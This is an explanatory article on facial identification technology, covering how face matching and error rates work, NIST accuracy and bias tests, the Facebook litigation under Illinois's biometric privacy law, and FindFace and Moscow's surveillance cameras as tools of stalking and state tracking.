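# Facial identification technology: stalking, mass surveillance and the law

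## How a computer puts a name to a face

Facial identification technology is software that works out who a person is from a picture of their face. Police forces use it to name suspects in camera footage and to look for wanted people in crowds. Border agencies use it to check travellers, shops use it to spot people they have banned, and some websites let anyone upload a photograph of a stranger and see where else that face appears online. The wider term "facial recognition" also covers unlocking a phone with your face. Engineers have worked on the problem since the 1960s, but software that works well on ordinary photographs is only about a decade old, and legislators, regulators and courts are still arguing over who may use it and on whom.

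The big improvement came from deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Patrick Grother is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the industry's best-known accuracy tests. His *Face Recognition* (2026) illustrates the improvement with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two leading products from 2014 failed to match the pictures, but products from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

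### From photograph to match

The software first searches the image for faces and draws a box around each one, a step called detection. In the next step, alignment, it locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that those landmarks are in roughly the same place every time.

A neural network then converts the aligned picture into a faceprint (also called an embedding or a template), a list of usually a few hundred numbers that represents the face in every later step. No single number measures the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. Developers train the network on huge sets of photographs labeled by person, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

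To compare two faceprints, many systems use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For faceprints *a* and *b*, the score is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors, so that only their direction affects the score. For example, with faceprints of just three numbers, (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96 against (0.8, 0.6, 0), close to the maximum of 1, but only 0.48 against (0, 0.6, 0.8).

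The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, above which the software reports a match. With a threshold of 0.7, the 0.96 pair counts as one person and the 0.48 pair as two. The system's owner picks the threshold, which Grother describes as a way of carrying out a policy. Raising it reduces false matches (reported matches between two different people) but misses more true ones. Scores also mean little on their own, because vendors use different scales. On the Lennon pictures, one modern product gave 6,803.72 and another 0.4118, and both were strong matches. Interpreting a score therefore requires measuring how often pairs of different people reach it.

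The name comes from the gallery, the collection of stored faceprints that a search runs against, whose owner attaches a label to each entry. Grother's examples of labels include a LinkedIn profile, a passenger on a particular flight, and an unknown person seen in London on 7 July 2005. A gallery can therefore link a face to a place and a time even when nobody knows who the person is. No algorithm can find someone who isn't in any gallery, which is why so many of the disputes over this technology are about where the gallery came from.

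### One comparison or three billion

Verification is a one-to-one check that a face belongs to the person it is supposed to, as when a phone checks that its user is its owner. Identification is a one-to-many search that compares a face with a gallery to find out whose it is. Both can use the same faceprints, but their errors have very different consequences. In NIST's announcement of its 2019 study of demographic differences, Grother pointed out that when a phone fails to recognise its owner, a second try usually fixes the problem, while a false match in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

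Identification comes in two forms. Retrospective facial recognition searches a gallery for a match to a face from an existing photograph or recording, such as a still from a shop's camera. The search usually involves one face and a very large gallery, and someone has time to study the results. Live facial recognition compares passers-by against a watchlist, a gallery of people the operator wants to be alerted to. This gallery is small, but the system scans thousands of faces, and an officer or guard may have seconds to decide whether to stop someone.

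In both forms, a larger gallery produces more false matches. If each comparison between strangers has a false match rate *f*, and the gallery holds *N* faceprints, a search should turn up about *N* × *f* false matches. Apple advertises a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, its phone-unlocking system. That is excellent for a phone, which makes one comparison, but a search of 3 billion faces at the same rate would produce about 3,000 false matches.

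For small galleries the more useful figure is the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery produces any false match at all:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

This probability is almost exactly *N* × *f* when *N* × *f* is far below 1. Grother gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alert, so with 10,000 visitors a day the casino would get about five false alerts a day.

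The formula assumes that a search is just *N* separate comparisons. Grother notes that some algorithms work differently and keep their rate of false results roughly constant as the gallery grows. Even so, larger galleries contain closer lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites an experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues in which adding people to a gallery raised the scores of strangers but left the scores of true matches largely unchanged. It also cites tests by Vareto and colleagues on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell steadily as the gallery grew.

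An operator can reduce false matches by raising the threshold. But to keep the expected number below one in a search of 3 billion faces, the operator needs an *f* below one in 3 billion, and many genuine matches from poor photographs would fail at that setting. Investigators therefore often do without a threshold and ask for a ranked list of candidates, such as the eight highest scores. The candidates are only leads. The software returns a full list even when the right person isn't in the gallery, in which case every name on it is wrong. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%.

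The identification then depends on the person who reviews the list, which is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Grother rates current algorithms as far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or in a hurry. People may still be better at ruling someone out, for instance by noticing a small mark in only one of the pictures. But the best lookalike out of millions is hard to tell from the person sought, and American police have arrested innocent people after such searches.

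### Looking for a few people in a crowd

A further problem in live use is that most people walking past are not wanted. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It produces 16 correct alerts and about 5 wrong ones, so roughly three in four alerts are correct.

If only 2 wanted people walk past the same camera, with the same software and threshold, the system can be expected to catch 1.6 of them and still flag about 5 innocent people. The share of alerts that are wrong rises to roughly three in four because there are fewer wanted people to find, even though the software works as well as before.

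A police force can therefore truthfully report that its system wrongly flags only 1 person in 10,000, while a critic truthfully replies that most of its alerts on a given day were mistakes. Both kinds of figure appear in the debate over the results British police have published from real deployments. The 1 in 10,000 rate also depends on the length of the watchlist, which the figure doesn't show. If the list holds 10,000 people and the simple formula applies, the false match rate per comparison has to be one in 100 million. Doubling the list at the same threshold would double the wrong alerts.

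### What the NIST tests measure

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation runs vendors' algorithms on photographs the vendors cannot see in advance. In the August 2026 round of one-to-many tests, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, reported first place in searches of a gallery of 12 million police mugshots. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. These are the company's own claims, and they don't include the error rate itself. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the gaps between vendors are narrowing and that vendors now compete on things like scale and matching faces in profile.

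ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that two years earlier, one of the top performers, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15% of the people it should have found. That is a very low rate, and the best algorithms have probably improved since. But a miss rate means little without the false match rate. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*, NIST compares vendors at a setting where 3 in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery give a false match. That setting is better suited to border checks or detective work than to scanning crowds on a street. At that rate, 50,000 passers-by who weren't in the gallery would set off 150 false alarms.

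Test photographs differ from street images. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a main test set of 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST has long included harder images as well. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, which covers algorithms that vendors submitted in November 2018, used profile views, webcam photos and "wild images" alongside frontal mugshots.

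On the street, people look down at their phones, turn away, and walk through shadow at some distance from the camera. Modern algorithms tolerate a surprising amount of this. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with later pictures. Ten algorithms ranked him first even from a full profile, though other pictures of him gave weak results or failed. Poor images can also implicate innocent people, because they can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger, and that turning the head away from the camera raises both kinds of error. Error rates measured on passport-style portraits are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a street camera will be.

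### Whose faces get mismatched

Error rates also differ between groups of people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a large study, found more false matches among women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young, with wide variation between algorithms. Accuracy has improved in general, but these differences persisted in the verification results of September 2026, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

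The gaps can be enormous. For one 2023 verification algorithm, at a single threshold, Grother gives a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. In a one-to-many test of another algorithm, about 1 search in 16 for East Asian women gave a false match, against about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. (NIST sorts people by country or region of birth, which only approximates ethnicity.)

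NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces many misses to photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. Better cameras would reduce these errors but would not eliminate false matches between similar-looking people, which occur even in pristine portraits. One possible cause of these false matches is a training set with too few faces from the group in question. Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation.

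The make-up of the gallery can then multiply the difference. Grother gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 people from a group whose members falsely match one another once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from a group whose members do so once in 10 million. An operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery. The smaller group gets about 200 false matches and the larger group about 8. A police gallery that over-represents a minority can produce this result even if every officer follows the rules.

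In a reasonable defense of the technology, *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, stressed that the most accurate identification algorithms in NIST's 2019 study had "undetectable" differences between groups. NIST advises buyers to know their algorithm, and a careful buyer can choose one of these. But that doesn't help people who walk past a camera whose owner chose a worse one.

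Misses follow a different pattern from false matches. In NIST's tests of an algorithm from the American company Clearview AI, the algorithm generally found men more easily than women and worked best on people between the ages of 30 and 60. But ten years after a photograph from people's early teens, it missed more men (22.3%) than women (15.5%).

Much of the public concern about bias goes back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how well three commercial products classified faces as male or female, and found error rates of up to 34.7% on darker-skinned women and below 1% on lighter-skinned men. The study was important, but people often cite it as evidence of mistaken identification, which it did not measure. The products were not comparing faces with a gallery or trying to identify anyone.

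### When the software is right

Wrongful stops are a real harm, and better software reduces them. Two other fears are about what happens when facial identification works. One is that one person can find another who does not want to be found. A violent former partner, or a man who photographed a woman on a train, needs only one picture and a large enough gallery. The other is that an institution can follow everyone by comparing faces from many cameras with a gallery of the whole population and recording who went where.

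More accurate facial identification makes both stalking and mass surveillance worse. A stalker learns very little from a search that returns 3,000 lookalikes, but if the right name is at the top of the list, they may have an address by the evening. Accuracy also helps a government find out who attended a protest. A perfect algorithm, with no false matches for any group, would end the complaint about mistaken identity but make people easier to find and follow than ever.

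## Facebook's photo tagging and the Illinois consent law

For years, Facebook's users built its gallery of identified faces by tagging friends in photographs. Each tag linked a face to a name and a profile. In 2010 the company launched Tag Suggestions, which used those tags to recognise the same people in new pictures and suggest their names to whoever had uploaded them.

### How Tag Suggestions worked

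Facebook's photo tagging had four steps, according to court papers published with *Patel v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The software first detected the faces in a photograph and then aligned them, both in the usual way. Third, it computed a faceprint for each face, which Facebook called a face signature. Fourth, it compared the signature with the stored "face templates" of Facebook users. A template was also a faceprint, but Facebook calculated it from a user's photographs to mark a boundary between that person's signatures and everyone else's, rather than to represent any single picture. If a new signature fell inside the boundary, Facebook suggested that user's name.

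Facebook stored the templates but said it never kept the signatures, and its opponents in court did not dispute this. The difference in what it stored later determined which people got paid.

Facebook made a template for any user tagged at least once, unless the user had opted out or did not meet other criteria. The company estimated that its software detected 90% of the faces in photographs and aligned 85% of those, so about 76% of all faces got a signature. In 2014 Facebook could match about 67% of detected faces to a user.

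The feature looked for the uploader's friends, so it mostly supplied names the uploader already knew. But the Ninth Circuit judges pointed out that Facebook could use the same templates to find someone in any of the hundreds of millions of photos that users uploaded each day, and to work out where that person had been and with whom. They thought Facebook could probably also use a template to identify a face in a surveillance photo from the street.

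Google and Facebook both built powerful face search engines but did not release them, according to Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote a book on the subject. In an interview for Allyn's *'Too dangerous'* (2023), Hill recalled Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, saying in 2011 that this was the one technology Google had developed and decided to hold back, because it was too dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a dictator's. Hill offered no similar explanation for Facebook. Both decisions were voluntary, since no federal law on facial recognition prevented either company, or the smaller companies that later released such search engines, from doing so.

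### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois's consent law was two years older than Tag Suggestions. State legislators passed it unanimously in 2008 after a campaign led by the ACLU of Illinois, according to the group's *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) opens with findings that mention finger-scan payments on trial at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, but not photo albums. The legislators worried that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

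The current text, as the Illinois General Assembly publishes it, protects "biometric identifiers", which are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the geometry of a hand or face. It also protects information based on one of these and used to identify someone. A company that wants to collect a faceprint has these duties:

1. It must publish a schedule for destroying faceprints. Each one has to go once it has served its purpose, and no later than three years after the person's last contact with the company.
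2. Before collecting anything, it must tell the person in writing that it is taking or storing a faceprint, why, and for how long.
3. It must then get a written release from the person. An electronic signature will do, and an employer may make the release a condition of the job.
4. It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the faceprint.
5. It may not pass the faceprint to anyone else without consent, except to complete a payment the person asked for or to comply with the law or a warrant.
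6. It must protect the faceprint at least as carefully as it protects other confidential information.

The ban on selling is stricter than the rest, because it contains no exception for people who agree to the sale.

The law's definition of biometric identifiers excludes photographs and information derived from them. Facebook could therefore argue that the law didn't cover a template computed from a photograph, while its users argued that computing one was what "scan of face geometry" meant. The trial judge considered this a genuine dispute for a jury, but the case settled before a jury heard it.

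Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. The winner gets $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is larger. The court can also award lawyers' fees and order the company to change its behavior. The fixed sums matter because almost nobody could prove how much money they lost when Facebook computed a template of their face. The sums are too small to justify a lawsuit over one person, but a suit on behalf of millions of people will attract good lawyers.

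Texas passed a similar consent law in 2009 and Washington followed in 2017, but both states left enforcement to the attorney general. Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026), an online legal guide, describes BIPA as the only biometric privacy law in the country that lets individuals sue companies directly. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015. Texas sued over the same feature in February 2022, about 13 years after passing its law, and the Texas Attorney General called the suit the first ever brought under it. A right that only one official can enforce may go unused for a long time.

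### The case against Facebook

The Illinois users filed three suits, which became a single case before Judge James Donato in the federal court for northern California. They complained that Facebook had taken their faceprints without giving written notice, obtaining a release or publishing a schedule for deletion. Facebook replied that they had no case because they had suffered no real-world harm, such as a lost job or even anxiety.

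That argument raised one question under Illinois law and another under the US Constitution. The Illinois Supreme Court answered the first, who counts as "aggrieved", in January 2019 in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a suit against the theme park company. It held that a person is aggrieved if a company has violated their rights under BIPA, and that they do not have to show any further injury.

The constitutional question was about standing, the rule that federal courts may only hear cases brought by people who have suffered a concrete injury. A legislature cannot create such an injury just by passing a law. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had turned away a man whose parking receipt showed his credit card's full expiry date, because nobody else had seen the receipt. In August 2019, it ruled in *Patel* that making a template of someone's face without consent was a concrete injury. The judges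 reasoned that this was an intrusion into private affairs, which American courts had long treated as an injury in itself.

Donato had reached the same conclusion a year earlier and explained why two previous BIPA suits had failed. In one, customers had put a finger on a scanner to rent a locker. In the other, players of a basketball video game had clicked through a notice and then held their faces up to a camera for about 15 minutes to create a character that looked like them. Those people knew what was happening and could have declined. Facebook's users said they had no such chance, because the company used pictures that they and their friends had uploaded for other reasons.

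The Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal, and the two sides agreed to settle for $550 million. Judge Donato refused to approve the deal, partly because the sum was a small fraction of the statutory damages and partly because it did not seem to require Facebook to change much. Facebook added $100 million, and Donato approved the new version in February 2021, calling it a landmark result (*In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021).

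Facebook estimated that the class, meaning everyone on whose behalf the plaintiffs sued, had about 6.9 million members. If all of them had claimed an equal share of the $650 million settlement, each would have received about $94, before lawyers' fees and other costs. The court expected each claimant to receive at least $345 because only 1,571,608 people, or roughly 23% of the class, sent in claims. That rate was still high for a consumer case, where 4% to 9% is typical.

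At one violation per person, the statutory damages for 6.9 million people would be $6.9 billion if Facebook had been negligent, and $34.5 billion if it had been reckless or had broken the law intentionally. The $650 million settlement was about 9% of the first figure and 2% of the second, so a few class members objected. Donato replied that a jury might have awarded nothing. Besides the argument about photographs, Facebook could have claimed that its servers were outside Illinois, that users had agreed to the scans, or that it had honestly believed it was obeying the law. Given these real risks, $345 seems a fair payment for a harm that caused most people no measurable loss. The settlement is less impressive as a deterrent to a company of Facebook's size.

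The settlement's other terms may have mattered more. Facebook agreed to switch face recognition off for every user who had not opted in, and one of its managers told the court under oath that the change would be global. It also agreed to delete the templates of class members who did not give fresh consent. In November 2021 the company, which had just renamed itself Meta, announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern about the technology and a lack of clear rules. The settlement did not require a shutdown, so crediting BIPA alone would be too simple, but the lawsuit had shown how much storing people's face templates without their consent could cost. Meta has since worked on face recognition for its smart glasses.

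Texas sued three months after that announcement. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years, which the Texas Attorney General described as the largest settlement a single state had ever obtained. Texas got more than twice the Illinois sum in less than half the time. Public enforcement can work when an official decides to use it. But the Texas money was payable to the state, while in Illinois most of the settlement went to people whose faces Facebook had scanned. Texas also sued after others had fought over the feature for years.

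### Damages that could ruin a company

Businesses make the serious objection that damages under BIPA can bear no relation to the harm. Many of the suits concern fingerprint clocks at work rather than face recognition. An employee may use such a clock several times a day for years, and until recently it was unclear whether that counted as one violation or thousands.

In 2023, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan. The judges recognised the potential for "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature, according to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). An article on Mondaq gives the example of Reginald Clay, who sued the Union Pacific railroad and could count 1,500 scans of his fingerprints. At $5,000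 each, those would come to $7.5 million.

Illinois changed the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation and owes at most one payment. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient, so a company that passes a faceprint to several recipients may still owe several payments.

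The legislature did not specify whether the limit covered lawsuits that were already under way. Several federal trial judges decided that it did not. One had first applied the limit, which left the plaintiff's claim too small for federal court, but reversed that decision in March 2025, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, overruled them in Clay's case and held that the limit does apply to pending lawsuits. As Sidley summarises the ruling, the amendment changed only the section on remedies, not the rules of conduct, and Illinois law applies such changes to pending cases. The court added that judges have discretion over BIPA damages, so $1,000 and $5,000 are maximums that no plaintiff is guaranteed. Illinois state courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state law, but Law360's *Biggest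 Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts still expected settlements to shrink.

The amendment solved the problem of the worker with 1,500 scans, but it does much less for a company with millions of users, because one payment per person still adds up to an enormous sum. It would not have changed the $34.5 billion calculation for Facebook.

Apple now faces a claim of that size. Its Photos app groups pictures by face, and since 2017 Apple has synced the associated data between a customer's devices through iCloud. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) bases its headline figure on 6.5 million people at $5,000 each. Apple says it cannot read the data or rebuild a face from it, and does not know who is in anyone's albums. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the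 judge rejected part of this defence, ruling that encrypted data in the cloud still counts as Apple's under BIPA. The judge also dissolved one of the three classes, but the rest of the case continues.

Samsung fared better than Facebook in a similar suit. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal because phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep faceprints on the customer's device, which is also better for privacy.

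In 2021, Judge Donato of the Northern District of California recognized that damages for a huge class might be so far out of proportion to the harm that they violate the company's constitutional right to due process. Some courts had refused to allow class actions for that reason, but he wrote that this "perversely insulates wrongful conduct from liability just for being widespread". Giving courts discretion over the amount is probably the best solution, though it leaves companies unable to predict what they might owe and makes the figures in the statute less meaningful than they look.

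### People without an account

Facebook could easily have asked for consent. It knew its users, they logged in regularly, and it could have shown each of them a page explaining the templates, with a button to agree or refuse. To tell people about the settlement money, the administrator emailed more than 15 million addresses and Facebook put notices in users' feeds. Facebook could have asked for permission in the same way. A consent law works well when a company can reach people this easily, provided that somebody can enforce it.

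Someone who has never joined Facebook can still appear in a friend's photograph. The text of BIPA protects such people because it covers any "person", not only customers, and the law can also help them in practice. In February 2026 a federal judge let Illinois graduates sue a ceremony photography company as a class (Mealey's, *Illinois Graduate Class Certified In BIPA Case Against Ceremony Photographer*, 2026). The company had used face recognition to find and sell each graduate's pictures. But those graduates knew which company had photographed them and when.

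Tag Suggestions was harder to fit under a consent rule because the software had to compute a face's signature before it could check whether the face belonged to a user, let alone one who had agreed. Taken literally, the rule would have required Facebook to get a release from everyone in a group photo before it knew who any of them were. The class covered only Illinois users with a stored template. Donato had rejected a broader class of users who appeared in any uploaded photo, because Facebook kept no signatures and could not reliably tell whether it had computed one from a given photo. Neither class included people without accounts.

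Clayton Zellmer, who did not use Facebook, sued separately after friends uploaded photographs of him. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta because a face signature that could not identify a non-user was not a biometric identifier. That is defensible for a string of numbers that the company discards and cannot connect to a name, but it also means that the law protects people only once the company can recognise them.

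The Apple case has a similar limit. The plaintiffs' lawyer has complained about faceprints of everyone in the photos, including children, but a class definition published by 9to5Mac covers people with at least 5,000 photos and videos in their own iCloud library. People who appear in someone else's photos are not in that class unless their own library is that large.

A company that collects strangers' faces from the web has no practical way to ask for their consent, so a law like BIPA amounts to a ban. Enforcing it depends on people finding out that a company they have never heard of has their faceprint. They can then sue, as people did in the case of Clearview AI, but a lawsuit years later cannot undo the searches that customers have already run. BIPA also exempts state and local government agencies and contractors working for them, so an Illinois police department does not need a release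 from anyone to search for a face.

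## FindFace and Moscow's street cameras

In February 2016, a Russian app called FindFace made face search available to the public, while Google and Facebook had kept their own face search engines private. Its users could photograph a stranger and search for the same face on VKontakte (VK), Russia's dominant social network. The recognition software came from NTechLab, a Moscow company that later became a supplier to the city's street camera network. Within a few years, both harassers and the government in Russia had used facial identification, partly with NTechLab's software.

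### Searching a social network by face

The developers presented FindFace as a way to meet people. Users could photograph someone they liked, find out who it was and "send them a friend request", as the app's maker said in a remark quoted by Fortune (2016). According to Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016), the app became popular in March, after a software engineer named Andrei Mima wrote about using it to find two women. Six years earlier, they had asked him to take their picture on a street in St Petersburg, but they had never told him how to reach them, so he couldn't send it. The security firm Kaspersky soon put the number of users at more than 500,000.

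FindFace needed only one social network, VK, because VK was so large and open. VK had about 200 million accounts, the South China Morning Post reported. FindFace could find only people with a VK account, and it did not work with Facebook, which organised its images differently. Global Voices explained that the app could search any tagged photo that a VK user had made public. VK's users had therefore built a gallery of named faces for NTechLab's software, just as Facebook's users had for Tag Suggestions. FindFace used its gallery to name strangers, whereas Facebook mostly suggested the names of the uploader's friends.

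Estimates of FindFace's accuracy varied with the photographs used. NTechLab boasted of beating Google in MegaFace, a University of Washington contest with a gallery of 1 million faces. Privacy International's *Facial recognition app may end public anonymity in Russia* gives a reliability of 70% for searches of VK profile pictures. ADMIN Magazine's *Russian FindFace App is a Privacy Nightmare* reports that Kaspersky found 9 out of 10 people using ideal, posed photos, though ten people are too few to establish a rate.

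A face search engine can be dangerous even if it is often wrong. FindFace returned the profiles of several similar-looking people, and a user could probably choose between them by age or home town. A wrong match is a serious mistake when it leads a police officer to stop someone, but a stalker can just try the next profile.

### Metro passengers and women in pornography

Egor Tsvetkov, a 21-year-old photographer, secretly photographed about 100 passengers who sat across from him on the St Petersburg metro, then looked them up on FindFace. Computerworld's *Your face is big data* (2016), named after his project, reports that he easily found 60% to 70% of those aged roughly 18 to 35 but had more trouble with older people. This was an art project and not a controlled experiment, but it is better evidence of the danger than Kaspersky's test, because a stalker is more likely to have a snapshot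 taken on a train than a good portrait.

Tsvetkov wanted to warn people, and told Global Voices that a serial killer or a debt collector could use the service. Three days after the press covered his project, users of Dvach, an anonymous Russian message board, began using FindFace to identify women who appeared in pornography or advertised on a prostitution website. They saved copies of the women's VK pages so that the women could not hide the information by deleting their accounts or changing their privacy settings, and messaged the women's families and friends about what they had found. The participants claimed to be acting out of moral outrage, and also complained that such women ignored men like them.

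VK quickly banned the group that the participants had set up on its site, after a complaint from an anti-sexist community. FindFace's founder, Maxim Perlin, said he could not stop people from using the service this way, but offered to provide information that would help find the harassers. He also noted that illegally distributing pornography was a felony in Russia. Blocking searches for women's faces would have been hard, since a search does not show why the user wants a name. But Perlin could have closed the public service, which stayed open for more than two years.

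Global Voices published examples of the messages, so the harassment is well documented, but the site did not count the women or find out what happened to them afterwards. Some of the victims may not have appeared in pornography. Kaspersky warned that trolls could easily bully a woman who only looked like an actress, and a search that returns lookalikes can be expected to cause that mistake.

FindFace went offline in September 2018 to offer "solutions tailored for government and business", according to Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019). The public could soon search VK by face again using a similar site called SearchFace, which later changed its name to FindClone. In January 2020 Bellingcat's writer called it one of the most "horrifyingly powerful" tools he had used online.

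### The camera network

NTechLab had government work before the app closed. During the 2018 football World Cup in Russia, its software monitored 1.8 million visitors through cameras in stadiums, fan zones and nearby cities, according to VSquare, an investigative journalism site. The software compared their faces with databases of criminals and other people of interest.

Moscow had begun its own trials in 2017. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights judgment about a protester's arrest, includes a short history of the network. More than 3,000 cameras had live facial recognition by September 2017, and the metro got it in spring 2018. By September 2020 the city had extended it to all its roughly 175,000 cameras, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000.

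Other counts are lower. The Moscow Times (2020) reported 105,000 cameras with the technology in March 2020, after the city had spent at least 3.3 billion roubles (about $50 million) on hardware. Human Rights Watch (2021) gave the city government's figure as 125,000 in September 2021. Some of these counts may leave out certain kinds of camera, but the network has kept growing. *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями* (Крачун, 2026) cites an industry executive who puts it at more than 287,000 cameras. That is about one for every 45 residents.

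According to Biometric Update, the footage goes to a central data store, which police search for suspects with a program called PARSIV. The metro has a separate system, Sfera. The city used algorithms from three companies, NTechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian, so a match in Moscow does not necessarily come from NTechLab's software.

Researchers cited by Biometric Update were most troubled by the gallery of reference pictures, because the city does not explain where the pictures come from. OVD-Info, an independent Russian human rights project, concluded in a 2022 report that police use photos from passports, social benefit cards and social networks. Every adult citizen must have an internal passport, so passport photos would let police search for nearly anyone.

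The citywide roll-out came during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reporter Umberto Bacchi wrote in 2020 that city officials said the cameras helped enforce the lockdown. After the lockdown ended, the cameras stayed and the police found other uses for them.

### Buying a month of someone's movements

Insiders and others with access to the system were soon selling its footage. The Moscow Times (2019) reported an investigation by the news outlet MBKh Media, which found live access to a single camera, along with footage from the past five days, on sale for tens of dollars. Unlimited access to the whole network cost 30,000 roubles, or $470.

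In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, tested whether she could buy facial recognition searches. She answered an advertisement on the messaging app Telegram, paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) and sent a photograph of herself. The seller did not ask who was in the picture or why she wanted the information. Two days later, Bacchi reported, she received 79 snapshots from the past month, with times and addresses. Her lawyer said the recurring locations showed where she lived and worked, and that a burglar or an abusive former partner could have used the list.

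Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the information about Kuznetsova's whereabouts was correct in 71% of cases. If that applies to all 79 snapshots, about 56 showed her and 23 showed other people. No court should convict anyone on evidence this unreliable, but a stalker could still use it by ignoring the addresses that appeared once and waiting at the one that appeared every evening.

The Moscow cameras could reveal a stranger's daily routine, which is more dangerous than the name FindFace could supply. Kuznetsova's purchase is also evidence that restricting facial recognition to the police does not make it safe. Any large system needs many people with access, and one dishonest person among them can sell searches to the public.

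The authorities responded by investigating two police officers. Moscow's Department of Technology, which runs the cameras, told Bacchi that reports of illegal access were rare, and that its recordings contained only images and no personal data. The second claim is a poor defence, because anyone who could run a face search on those images could learn where a person had been. Kuznetsova and Roskomsvoboda sued for damages and asked the court to suspend facial recognition until there were clear rules for it.

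### Arresting a man with a cardboard figure

The activist Alena Popova and the opposition politician Vladimir Milov had earlier asked a Moscow court to ban facial recognition at mass events, including protests, and lost in March 2020. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights that July, but the Court ruled on the technology in a different case.

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. The figure held a banner with a partly profane complaint about the charge. The metro police's anti-extremism unit found pictures and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. These did not name him, but the police identified him in less than two days and found his home address. On 30 August they arrested him at a metro station. He said officers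 told him the cameras had recognised him.

Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without telling the authorities in advance, unless the demonstrator uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, then about €283.

Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, because they had identified him very quickly and the government offered no other explanation. The government also did not comment when the Court asked directly about facial recognition, and it defended the arrest by citing a decree on cameras that identify people in the metro. This approach to evidence could be as important as the rest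 of the judgment, because most people whom police identify secretly will have the same difficulty proving it.

In July 2023 the judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression (Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights) and his right to private life (Article 8). The freedom of expression finding was fairly simple, because his protest was peaceful and caused no disruption, and the Russian courts had punished him only for not giving notice.

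Under Article 8, a government may interfere with private life only if it acts in accordance with the law, has a legitimate aim, and does no more than is "necessary in a democratic society". The judges decided the case on necessity. They accepted that the police had some legal basis, but strongly doubted that the law was good enough, because it allowed biometric processing in connection with any court proceedings, without limiting its purposes or whom the police could target.

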